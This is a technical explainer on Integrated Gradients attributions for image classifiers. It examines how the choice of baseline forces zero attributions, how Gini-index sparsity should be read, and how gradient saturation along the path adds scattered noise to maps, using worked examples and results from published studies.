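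Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, attributions stay the same when a pixel's scale changes, say from 0–1 to 0–255, provided that the image, baseline and score function change to match. The path must then have the same shape for every image, so it is enough to consider the path from all black to all white. All pixels have equal values at both ends of that path, so symmetry preservation makes them change together in a straight line.

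This is the first of four sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

| Distinctive condition | What it requires | Other conditions in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable pixels with equal values get equal attributions | A single monotone path; affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | If the baseline is zero and the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, attributions are proportional to the inputs | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
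| Symmetric monotonicity | A pixel whose gradient is never larger than another's gets no more attribution per unit of displacement; a pixel at its baseline value gets zero | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b); for ReLU networks also non-decreasing positivity |
| Rule for products of powers | Each pixel's share is proportional to its exponent | Attributions of the score's Taylor approximations converge to those of the score |

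The last set covers only smooth scores. With a black baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example for it amounts to x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂. When the two pixels have the same value, Integrated Gradients gives pixel 1 a share of 100/101 and pixel 2 1/101, while Shapley–Shubik gives each a half. They consider the first division equitable and the second naive, but which division is better depends on the question. If both pixels are white, slightly dimming pixel 1 lowers the score a hundred times as fast as dimming pixel 2, but painting either one black removes the whole score.

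They admit that proportionality makes more sense for investors in a common fund than for the inputs of a model. They also think it unlikely that any one attribution method is best, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They use the axioms in the left-hand column as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is the right choice. The second half of symmetric monotonicity matters most for sparse maps. It requires a zero attribution for any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline, however the classifier uses that pixel.

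### From zero to "unused"

By sensitivity (b), a pixel that the classifier does not use gets zero attribution. Similarly, if a pixel's gradient stays between −0.01 and 0.01 along the whole Integrated Gradients path, the size of its attribution is at most 0.01 times the size of its change from the baseline to the image. A nonzero attribution therefore shows that the pixel affects the score somewhere along that path. The axioms do not imply that a pixel with zero attribution is unused.

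An input can get zero attribution even when the score depends on it, as an example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare two methods shows. The score is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The straight path between them consists of the points (α, 3α), with α going from 0 to 1. Since x₁ is the smaller value along this path, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley–Shubik gives (½, ½), because the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the second of the two inputs changes, and each input is second in half of the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call x₁ the critical variable and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. But the zero for x₂ is misleading as a guide to what the score uses, because setting either input to 0 removes the whole score.

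In the toy classifiers with four pixels, pixel 1 got zero because it already had its baseline value. Here x₂ is far from its baseline value and gets zero because the score's gradient with respect to x₂ is zero at every point on the path. The score depends on x₂ only at inputs off the path.

The effect on sparsity grows with the number of pixels. For example, if the score is the smallest of 100 pixel values, all different and none of them black, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes the whole score to the darkest pixel. The map then has a Gini index of 0.99, the highest possible for 100 pixels. Shapley–Shubik attributes the same amount to every pixel, which gives an index of 0. Painting any one pixel black would reduce the score to zero, so an Integrated Gradients map can be as sparse as possible even when the score depends on every pixel.

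Such a map is also unstable. If a function takes the minimum of two pixels with values 1 and 0.99, the second pixel gets the whole attribution, but it all moves to the first pixel if the values change to 0.99 and 1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no fixed limit on how much the map changes relative to a change in the image.

An attribution can also be zero because positive and negative gradients cancel along the path. Suppose the score is 4x(1 − x) for a single pixel x, which is white (x = 1), and the baseline is black (x = 0). The gradient is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second, so the attribution is 0. Painting the pixel black would leave the score at 0, but dimming it to half brightness would raise the score to 1.

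Large attributions can also mislead when pixels are redundant, because removing one of them may not change the score. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) reaches 1 halfway along the path from a black baseline to two white pixels, and stays there. Each pixel has a gradient of 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each gets ½. But the score stays at 1 if we paint either pixel black, and falls to 0 only if we paint both. Shapley–Shubik gives the same attributions, and proportionality requires them, because the score depends only on the sum of the two inputs, which are equal. With 100 white pixels, each gets 0.01, and we could paint any 99 of them black without changing the score.

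### Objections from theory

Several papers have turned examples like these into general results. Most of them test whether an attribution describes how the score responds to small changes in the image, which Integrated Gradients was not designed to do. Their criticism therefore matters more to a user who wants to know about such changes than to one who wants to explain the difference in score between the image and the baseline.

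Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no attribution map can in general satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence. A map has weak dependence if it stays the same throughout each region of images in which a piecewise-linear network has a constant gradient. The result holds even under a looser definition of completeness, which requires only that the score can be recovered from the map and the image. Under the ordinary definition, the two properties conflict because a map that is constant in a region has a constant sum, but the score changes as the image moves through the region.

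Srinivas and Fleuret give an example with a black baseline. The score is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The score is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, yet x₂ gets the larger attribution at the first and x₁ at the last, which they find counter-intuitive.

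The result looks less strange without the example's jumps. The score x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) is continuous, agrees with the example's score in both regions and gives the same attributions. It is also a sum of one term in x₁ and one in x₂. At (1.5, 1.5), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by exactly 2.5, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 3.5. The attributions therefore correctly describe the change from the baseline but not the slope at the input, and the theorem shows that one map cannot generally describe both. Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by attributing part of the score to the network's bias terms as well as to the pixels.

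A second argument derives the plain gradient from a definition of faithfulness. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call an attribution method locally faithful in a qualitative sense if a positive value means that a small increase in the feature raises the class probability and a small decrease lowers it, with the reverse for a negative value. They show that the attributions of such a method never have the opposite sign to the gradient. Integrated Gradients attributions sometimes do. For the score 4x(1 − x), with a pixel at 0.75 and a black baseline, the attribution is +0.75 but the gradient is −2, so a small increase in the pixel's brightness lowers the score.

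In the quantitative version, the attributions s have to predict the effect of a small change h,

C(x + h) = C(x) + h·s + e(h),

where C is the class probability and the error e(h) shrinks faster than h. Only the gradient satisfies this. That is close to a restatement of what a derivative is, so most of the argument lies in the choice of definition. For the earlier single-pixel score, 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, dimming the pixel by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.0044. The gradient predicts 0.0034, and the attribution, read as a rate, predicts 0.099.

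The result also assumes a differentiable classifier and continuous data. Potyka and colleagues count integer pixel values as discrete, and blame this for the noisy gradients that others have found on images. They tested their theory on tables of measurements, so their recommendation to use gradients does not directly apply to images.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. In its setting, a user wants to know how a model behaves when one feature of an input varies within a small range, for example whether the score rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user must choose between two such behaviours using only the attributions for that input. With any complete and linear method, the specificity and sensitivity of the user's test, which are its guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two behaviours,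 add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip achieves.

Besides completeness and linearity, the proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range in question and that the class of possible models includes piecewise-linear functions with any chosen behaviour near the input. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. The proof then constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution.

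A pixel can get zero attribution whether the model ignores it or is sensitive to it. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel with value x = 0.9, and the baseline is black (x = 0). Model A returns 0 for every value of x. Model B's score falls in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.8, then rises steeply through 0 at x = 0.9 to 0.5 at x = 1. Both models score 0 at the baseline and at the image, so by completeness the pixel's attribution is 0 in both. Yet changing the pixel by 0.1 in either direction moves model B's score by 0.5 and leaves model A's unchanged. In both models, the zero correctly indicates that painting the pixel black does not change the score.

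The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks might do better. For the simple models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution and the local slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. However, their condition on the baseline excludes black, a baseline of 0. With that baseline, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1. This happens in about 15% of cases for n = 2 and 30% for n = 10.

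They also trained ten small convolutional networks on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For 20 test images per dataset, they varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tried to tell from the attributions whether brightening a pixel raised the score and whether the pixel was among the more influential ones. Integrated Gradients, computed with 20 steps, did about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients and two other local methods, although gradients can in theory answer such questions perfectly if the changes are small enough. The image results are therefore evidence against using any of these maps to judge single pixels, rather than against Integrated Gradients in particular. On tabular data, the local methods sometimes did much better than Integrated Gradients.

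The common reply to all three objections is that an attribution describes the change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it with what would have happened without that cause. The reply is sound for models A and B and for the continuous version of Srinivas and Fleuret's score. Each input contributes separately in these cases, so its attribution is exactly the drop in the score when that input alone returns to its baseline value.

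The reply supports reading each pixel's attribution on its own only when inputs don't interact, and they do interact in any useful image classifier. The min example already uses a change to the baseline, and x₂ still gets zero attribution even though setting it alone to its baseline value removes the entire output. Integrated Gradients divides up the effect of changing all the pixels together, in proportion, and only the total is guaranteed to match the effect of a change someone could make to the image. Reading the blank part of a sparse map as unused is a claim about the effect of changing that part alone.

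A more direct way to answer that question is to change the pixels and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random sampling detects any sufficiently large effect with probability approaching 1 as the number of runs grows. If only one pixel varies and the score changes by no more than one unit per unit of brightness, their formula implies that five runs detect an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05 at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels varying together, such as a watermark, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

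## How the baseline removes pixels from the map

A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets zero attribution, however large its gradients are, because Integrated Gradients multiplies their average by the difference between the two values. With a black baseline, every black pixel in a photograph is therefore blank on the map. This happens with any network, even an untrained one, so these zeros don't show whether the classifier uses those pixels.

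Pixels close to the baseline value also fade from the map, because they differ little from it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this as a drawback of a black baseline. Another drawback is that an all-black image is usually an outlier for a pretrained network, so the map is based on comparing the photograph with an implausible image.

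The forced zeros raise the Gini index by an amount we can calculate. If a fraction p of the pixels has zero attribution, and the other pixels have a Gini index of G₁ among themselves, the index of the whole map is

G = p + (1 − p) · G₁.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out in *A Note about* that nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels get zero attribution, so the map has a Gini index of about 0.8 even if all the other pixels have equal attributions.

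### One model, three maps

A model with two pixels and the score F = x₂ − x₁ is a simple edge detector that responds when the left pixel is dark and the right one is light. For the input (0, 1), a black pixel beside a white one, the score is 1. The gradient is −1 for pixel 1 and 1 for pixel 2 at every input, so each pixel's attribution is its gradient times its displacement from the baseline.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Displacements | Attributions | Gini index |
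|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Grey (½, ½) | 0 | (−½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 |

All three baselines score 0, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and all three maps add up to 1, as completeness requires. The black and white baselines give maps with the highest Gini index possible for two pixels, but each map highlights a different pixel. The grey baseline gives a map with no sparsity.

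Every map is correct. The two pixels don't interact in this model, so each attribution equals the drop in the score when that pixel alone is set to its baseline value. Painting pixel 2 black lowers the score from 1 to 0, while painting pixel 1 black doesn't change the score because the pixel is already black. But anyone who assumes that the model ignores blank pixels would wrongly conclude from the first map that it ignores pixel 1, and from the second that it ignores pixel 2.

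Captum has an option to leave out the displacement, which gives (−1, 1) with all three baselines, so both pixels appear. But these values add up to 0 instead of 1, so they no longer divide up the score. In a nonlinear network, they would also depend on the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the path.

### What a missing pixel looks like

The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted it to have a score near zero and to contain no signal at all, so that the map would show only features of the input. A score near zero was not enough, because an image constructed to fool the network can have one too, and its peculiarities would then show up in the map. For object recognition, they thought a black image contained no signal. Pure noise contains none either, but they expected black to give cleaner pictures of edges.

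An image classifier has no input value that means "missing". Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the baseline has to be a valid input, which makes its values ambiguous. Black can mean that a pixel is missing or that the object is black.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from several inputs, including blood sugar, and the baseline is zero for every input. If the patient's blood sugar were zero, it would get an attribution of zero, although that level would be fatal.

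Their study in the online journal Distill compared baselines on Inception V4, a network with over 80% accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. They mapped four photographs, using 500 steps or samples for each. With a black baseline, the map of a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale, and the map of a goldfinch highlighted the green background. In an interactive figure, readers can choose another colour from the photograph as the baseline. Pixels of that colour then disappear from the map, even if they belong to the main object.

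They considered several alternatives to a single colour, each of which makes a different assumption about a missing pixel.

| Baseline | Assumption about a missing pixel | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | It has that colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| Most distant image | It has the allowed value farthest from its real one | The baseline still contains much of the photograph |
| Blurred copy | It resembles the average of its surroundings | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little attribution |
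| Uniform noise | Every value is equally likely, whatever the neighbours are | One random image can match some pixels by chance |
| Gaussian noise around the photograph | It is near its real value and varies independently of its neighbours | The same chance matches |
| Training images | It looks as it does in some other photograph | The map needs more samples to settle |

Using the most distant image as the baseline removes the forced zeros, because every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least half the brightness range. In the two-pixel model, the most distant image from (0, 1) is (1, 0), and the attributions are (1, 1). But this baseline contains an edge facing the other way and has a score of −1. The attributions therefore add up to 2 and explain the change from one edge to the opposite one, not from no edge to an edge.

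With a blurred baseline, a different set of pixels gets zero attribution, namely those that blurring leaves unchanged. These include pixels in the middle of an evenly coloured patch, whatever its colour. The map can therefore reduce a plain object to its outline, which may look like evidence that the classifier relies on shape.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when they replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that the fill value can favour a similar baseline. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. They drew no conclusion about which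 baseline is best.

In one experiment on a modified version of MNIST, a black baseline would hide the main cue for the digit 0. Each image had a patch in the top left corner with a brightness of 255 · y/9, where y is the digit shown. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. For the digit 0, the patch is black, so a black baseline must give it zero attribution even though its brightness identifies the digit. Most training images have a brighter patch, so using them as baselines can give the black patch a nonzero attribution.

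### Averaging over many baselines

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, turned the use of training images into a method called Expected Gradients. It averages Integrated Gradients over all of them as baselines:

EG_i(x) = E[ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i ].

The average is over baselines x′ drawn from the training set and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We estimate it by drawing one baseline and one position per sample, so 500 samples take 500 gradients, the same number as 500 steps of Integrated Gradients. The attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues found that this total converges more slowly than it does with a single baseline.

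With Expected Gradients, a black pixel no longer automatically gets a zero, as long as some training images are brighter there. In the two-pixel model, if half the training images are all black and half all white, the maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) average to (½, ½). Erion and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic, non-image data with correlated features. Expected Gradients did better on 17 of 18 measures, though often by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667.

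Averaging over baselines still forces some attributions to zero. For a linear score, Expected Gradients gives the same result as Integrated Gradients with the average training image as the baseline, so a pixel whose value equals its training average gets zero. With the same black and white training images and the input (½, 1), the attributions are (0, ½). Pixel 1 affects the score as strongly as pixel 2, but its differences of ½ from black and −½ from white cancel. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) raise a similar objection in *GANMEX*, that the average image often resembles a uniform one because objects appear in different parts of different photographs.

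Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that Expected Gradients puts too much weight on the background. They base this on their judgment of example maps. The method can have this effect because, when the baseline is another photograph, nearly every background pixel has a displacement and can get credit for no longer showing what the other photograph showed there. Similarly, in the two-pixel model with a white baseline, pixel 1 gets its attribution of 1 for no longer being white. The map then partly describes the baselines, which Sundararajan and colleagues had hoped to avoid by choosing a blank image.

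A classifier may well use the background, so the example maps don't show that this weight is wrong. In the same paper, Expected Gradients did better than Integrated Gradients with a black baseline when pixels were inserted in order of attribution (0.526 against 0.489 on ResNet-34, and 0.443 against 0.425 on VGG-16, where higher is better). Yang and colleagues used only 20 baselines per image, with one gradient for each, and Expected Gradients improved when they allowed more. Some of the weight on the background in their maps may therefore be sampling noise.

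Their own method draws its baselines only from training images that give network outputs similar to the input's. It scored 0.547 and 0.487 on the same two networks. But if most of the baselines for a goldfinch are also goldfinches, the map explains what distinguishes this goldfinch from the others, and features they share may get little attribution.

### A baseline from another class

Shih and colleagues choose the opposite kind of baseline, one from a different class, because they want to explain why the classifier chose class A and not class B. An answer to "why apple?" could involve the round shape, but an answer to "why apple and not orange?" should involve only what separates the two, such as colour. Subtracting one class's score from the other's is not enough if the baseline is black, because the score for "orange" probably stays near zero all the way from a black image to an apple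 and so adds almost nothing to the map. In their experiments, the maps with a black baseline hardly changed when they chose a different class for the contrast.

Their method, GANMEX, builds the baseline with a generative adversarial network, a system in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. For an image x and a target class t, the ideal baseline is the image x̃ that minimises

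‖x − x̃‖ − log R(x̃) − log S_t(x̃).

The first term keeps the baseline close to the original image. R is the probability that the baseline is a realistic image, and S_t is the probability that the classifier being explained gives to the target class. For a handwritten 0 contrasted with a 6, the generator should keep the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erase the top right of the 0 and complete the lower loop of the 6. The pixels of that missing loop are part of the reason why the 0 is not a 6, but a black baseline leaves them out of the map because they are black in the 0.

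Shih and colleagues expect a sparser map to be more likely to be correct when it contrasts two similar classes, because such classes differ in few features and a correct map should therefore highlight few pixels. They used the Gini index to measure the sparsity of Integrated Gradients maps with three baselines: black, the nearest training image of the target class, and the GANMEX image. They also measured it for Expected Gradients with baselines from the target class only.

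| Dataset | Black | Nearest training image | GANMEX | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.827 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.615 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.565 | 0.639 | 0.626 | 0.522 |

A black baseline did not give the sparsest maps on any of the datasets. It came close on MNIST, and Shih and colleagues suspected this was because it incorrectly hid key features. They did not test this separately, but the formula for forced zeros supports it. If 80% of the pixels are black, an index of 0.909 for the whole map corresponds to only about 0.55 among the pixels that could get an attribution. The black baseline lost its advantage on colour photographs, where few pixels are exactly black.

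The same appendix reports indices of 0.047 for DeepLIFT and 0.062 for occlusion (replacing one pixel at a time) on MNIST with a black baseline. Those values can't be right for the raw maps, because both methods give zero to black pixels, so their indices should also be about 0.8 or higher. The comparison between attribution methods is therefore unreliable, and the comparison between baselines needs some caution too.

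A GANMEX map can also be sparse without being informative. The generator copies much of the original image into the baseline, and every pixel it copies exactly gets zero attribution, as black pixels do with a black baseline. On SVHN, the average distance between image and baseline was 3.42 for GANMEX and 26.52 for black. Concentrating the change in a few pixels raises the Gini index, but a smaller change overall does not, because halving every pixel's difference from the baseline would leave the index unchanged if the gradients stayed the same. The map is then sparse because the generator changed few pixels, and it is informative only if those changes affected the features the classifier relies on. Including the classifier in the generator's training makes that more likely but does not guarantee it.

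Some classes also differ in more than a few pixels. Shih and colleagues used images from BAM, a dataset that combines cut-out objects with background scenes. They treated each combination of an object (pizza or stop sign) and a scene (bedroom or bamboo forest) as a class. They then divided the average absolute attribution in the area that two classes shared by the average in the area where they differed, so lower values are better. When only the object differed, the ratio was 0.71 with a black baseline and 0.46 with GANMEX. When only the scene differed, it was 2.44 with the black baseline and 1.03 with GANMEX. Even with GANMEX, the shared object therefore got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene that separated the classes. A correct map would have to cover the large area around the object here, so a sparser map would not be more likely to be right.

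Other measurements in the paper don't consistently favour the sparser maps. Expected Gradients produced less sparse maps than GANMEX on MNIST and SVHN, but scored higher on a measure of how well attributions match the effect of altering single pixels (0.407 against 0.280 on MNIST, and 0.548 against 0.270 on SVHN). When Shih and colleagues changed the 100 highest-ranked pixels one after another, GANMEX did better on MNIST and SVHN, and Expected Gradients did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

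### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers confirm that the choice of baseline matters, but they have not settled on one. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, combines the effects of inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution, and higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. Yang and colleagues, who introduced DiffID, fill removed pixels with an average value, which may favour baselines close to that value.

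*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) argues that a neutral baseline must lie on the decision boundary, where the network prefers neither class. Many points can meet this condition. If the two-pixel model decides by the sign of its score, black, white and grey all lie on the boundary but give three different maps. Morasso and colleagues therefore add a criterion for selecting one boundary point for each input. They tested the procedure only on synthetic data, so it is not yet clear whether it works on photographs.

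Several methods combine baselines or draw them from selected groups of images. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses baselines of black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and random noise, and gives more weight to those with a higher "fitness score". The weights determine which pixels appear. In the two-pixel model, a weight of w on black and 1 − w on white gives the map (1 − w, w), so changing w can produce any division of the attribution between the two pixels.

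For microscope slides of tissue, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) compares slides that contain a tumour with patches from slides that don't. It avoids using the dataset's average as a baseline because that favours the more common class, and random patches because they may come from the same class as the input. This again contrasts classes, but doesn't try to match the baseline to the individual image, so unrelated differences between two slides can also enter the map.

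### When the zero is right, and what to report

Sturmfels and colleagues also offer a defence of the forced zero. They point out that the inventors of Integrated Gradients knew about it and that it is central to the idea of a baseline, since a method should not highlight missing features. If black means "absent", a black pixel is absent from both the baseline and the input, so its value can't explain a difference between them. In the killer whale picture, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline divides up the rise in the score as the picture brightens. The whale's black patches stay black throughout, so the whole rise is attributed to the pixels around them.

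This defence is sound if the user wants to know which pixels raised the score by becoming brighter than black, but not if they want to know which pixels the classifier relies on, because the rise may depend on the contrast between the white and black patches. In the two-pixel model, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes the whole edge to the bright pixel.

Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. They recommend a blurred or average image instead, citing Sturmfels and colleagues, who had not said which baseline was best. Both alternatives also leave some pixels blank in the map, so the recommendation is too strong as a general rule.

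Sarpong and Commey's survey includes a useful reporting checklist. It requires authors to state which baseline they used or, if they averaged over several, the distribution they drew from and the number of samples. The example for an image classifier specifies a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels. Writing "zero baseline" can be ambiguous. If the software subtracts the average colour from every image before the network receives it, an array of zeros is a grey image, not a black one.

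Anyone who draws conclusions from a map's sparsity needs to report more than the checklist requires, starting with the share of pixels at or near their baseline values and the Gini index of the remaining pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly compared maps from different networks, they made a similar correction by leaving out the pixels whose attributions a black baseline had set to zero.

The second is a map of the same image with a contrasting baseline, such as white if the first was black. Every pixel is at least half the brightness range away from one of the two baselines, so a pixel that is blank in both maps can't be blank only because it is close to the baseline. Its average gradient must be close to zero on at least one of the paths. The pixel may still matter to the score away from those paths, as x₂ did in the min(x₁, x₂) example.

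## How gradients along the path produce scattered pixels

The baseline determines which pixels a map must leave blank. Isolated bright pixels in places that seem unrelated to the predicted class are the opposite fault, and maps of photographs have it too. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) shows a map for the prediction "house finch" that marks the bird but also has speckle all over the background.

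*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat et al., 2017) considers two explanations for similar speckle in plain gradient maps. The scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, or the gradient may be a poor measure of importance because it fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the learned model or a limitation of the attribution method.

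### A flat score with large gradients

As α, the position on the path, increases, the score typically rises over a short stretch and then levels off. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Inception-v3 classifies a photograph of a harvester, with a grey baseline. The logit for "harvester" rises mostly before α = 0.33 and then stays almost constant up to the full photograph. The gradient is largest during the rise but remains well above zero after the logit levels off. Kapishnikov and colleagues found the same pattern with a black baseline. Between α = 0.3 and 1, the score hardly changed while the gradients stayed large.

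In the one-ReLU network earlier, the score levelled off because the gradient was zero, so the flat stretch added nothing to the attribution. A photograph has many inputs, each with a term equal to its displacement times its gradient. As in the proof of completeness, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of these terms, so it is flat whenever they cancel, and the individual terms can still be large. If one pixel's term is +3 and another's is −3 over a flat stretch of length 0.7, that stretch adds 2.1 to the first pixel's attribution and −2.1 to the second's.

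We should expect large gradients even where the score is flat along the path. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that every image on the path is very close to other images with very high and very low scores, so the score must be steep in some directions.

The balancing happens between pixels at one position on the path. A single pixel's attribution would still be small if its gradient kept changing sign along the path, because the integral would average the changes out. For example, if a pixel's term is +3 or −3 at random on each of 100 equal segments, its attribution is typically only about 0.3. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) models the fluctuations this way, as uncorrelated noise added to a smooth signal. But Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different positions on a real path tend to point in similar directions. The fluctuations then cancel only partly along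 the path, and pixels that contribute nothing to the score can keep a sizeable attribution.

### Why single pixels stand out

What a flat stretch adds to a map can appear as isolated dots rather than smooth patches, partly because a pixel's gradient is erratic. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed the pixel values of one photograph in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images looked identical to a person. The network classified every image in between correctly, yet the gradients for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed markedly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

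Gradients can change erratically between nearby inputs even in an untrained network. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compared gradients at different inputs in ReLU networks with random weights. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs have related gradients. In a plain feedforward network with L layers, the correlation between gradients shrinks in proportion to 1/2^L, which is about a thousandth for ten layers, and the gradient increasingly resembles white noise as layers are added.

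*Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of the fine-grained pattern to max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. For four neighbouring values, the gradient of the maximum is 1 for the largest and 0 for the other three, whereas the gradient of the average is ¼ for each. In the paper's experiments, replacing max-pooling with average-pooling in a ResNet clearly reduced this fine detail in the gradients.

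Some of the dots may still mark pixels that the network uses. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. If so, a method that smooths the dots away is less faithful because it describes a smoother model than the actual network.

Scattered dots can also make a map look sparse. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than average, which leaves the rest of an unclipped picture almost black. Even without such outliers, noise has a Gini index well above zero. If every attribution is an independent draw from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the index of a large map is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An index of about 0.5 on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network uses few pixels.

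### How much of the map comes from the flat stretch

Miglani and colleagues measured the effect by cutting the path in two. They chose a threshold ψ, such as 90%, and found the first position α* at which the score exceeds that fraction of its total rise:

F(x′ + α*(x − x′)) = F(x′) + ψ · (F(x) − F(x′)).

Left IG is the Integrated Gradients integral from 0 to α*, and Right IG is the integral from α* to 1. Each pixel's Left IG and Right IG attributions add up to its ordinary Integrated Gradients attribution. By completeness, the Left IG attributions sum to 90% of the rise in the score, and the Right IG attributions sum to the remaining 10%.

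The experiment used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the logit of the labelled class, a baseline of zeros and 200 steps. The table gives the averages for ψ = 90%. The ratio is the total absolute attribution in Right IG divided by the total in Left IG. Cosine similarity is 1 when two maps are proportional.

| Network | α* | Ratio, right to left | Similarity of Left IG to full map | Similarity of Right IG to full map |
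|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On an image with a right-to-left ratio of 2.54, the right part of the path contributes about 72% of the absolute attribution in the two parts, although it accounts for only a tenth of the rise. A ratio of 1.82 corresponds to about 65%. With a threshold of 99%, the right part accounts for only 1% of the rise, yet the ratios were still 1.60, 1.07 and 0.80.

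On Inception-v3, the right part also makes up 72% of the path's length, so the stretch where the network settles on its answer contributes roughly as much per unit of length as the stretch after it. Individual images can differ from these averages, and α* marks only the first time the score passes the threshold. If the logit overshoots its final value, the rise above that value and the fall back to it both happen in the right part, so that part isn't flat throughout.

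Left IG and Right IG also differ in which pixels they mark as important. The average cosine similarity between their maps was only 0.26 on Inception-v3, 0.35 on ResNet-50 and 0.47 on VGG-19, and the Right IG maps looked much noisier.

The obvious remedy is to keep only the left part of the path, which gives Left IG. Miglani and colleagues scored each map by the difference between the effect of removing its highest-ranked pixels and that of removing its lowest-ranked ones, so a higher score is better. On Inception-v3, Left IG scored 0.284, the full map 0.249 and Right IG 0.157. The order was the same on the other two networks, and Left IG scored 11% to 17% higher than the full map. Left IG was also more stable under small random changes to the image.

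But a ranking unrelated to the network would score about 0 on this test, and Right IG scored more than half as high as Left IG on all three networks. So the gradients on the flat part of the path still carry some information, though less than those on the rise.

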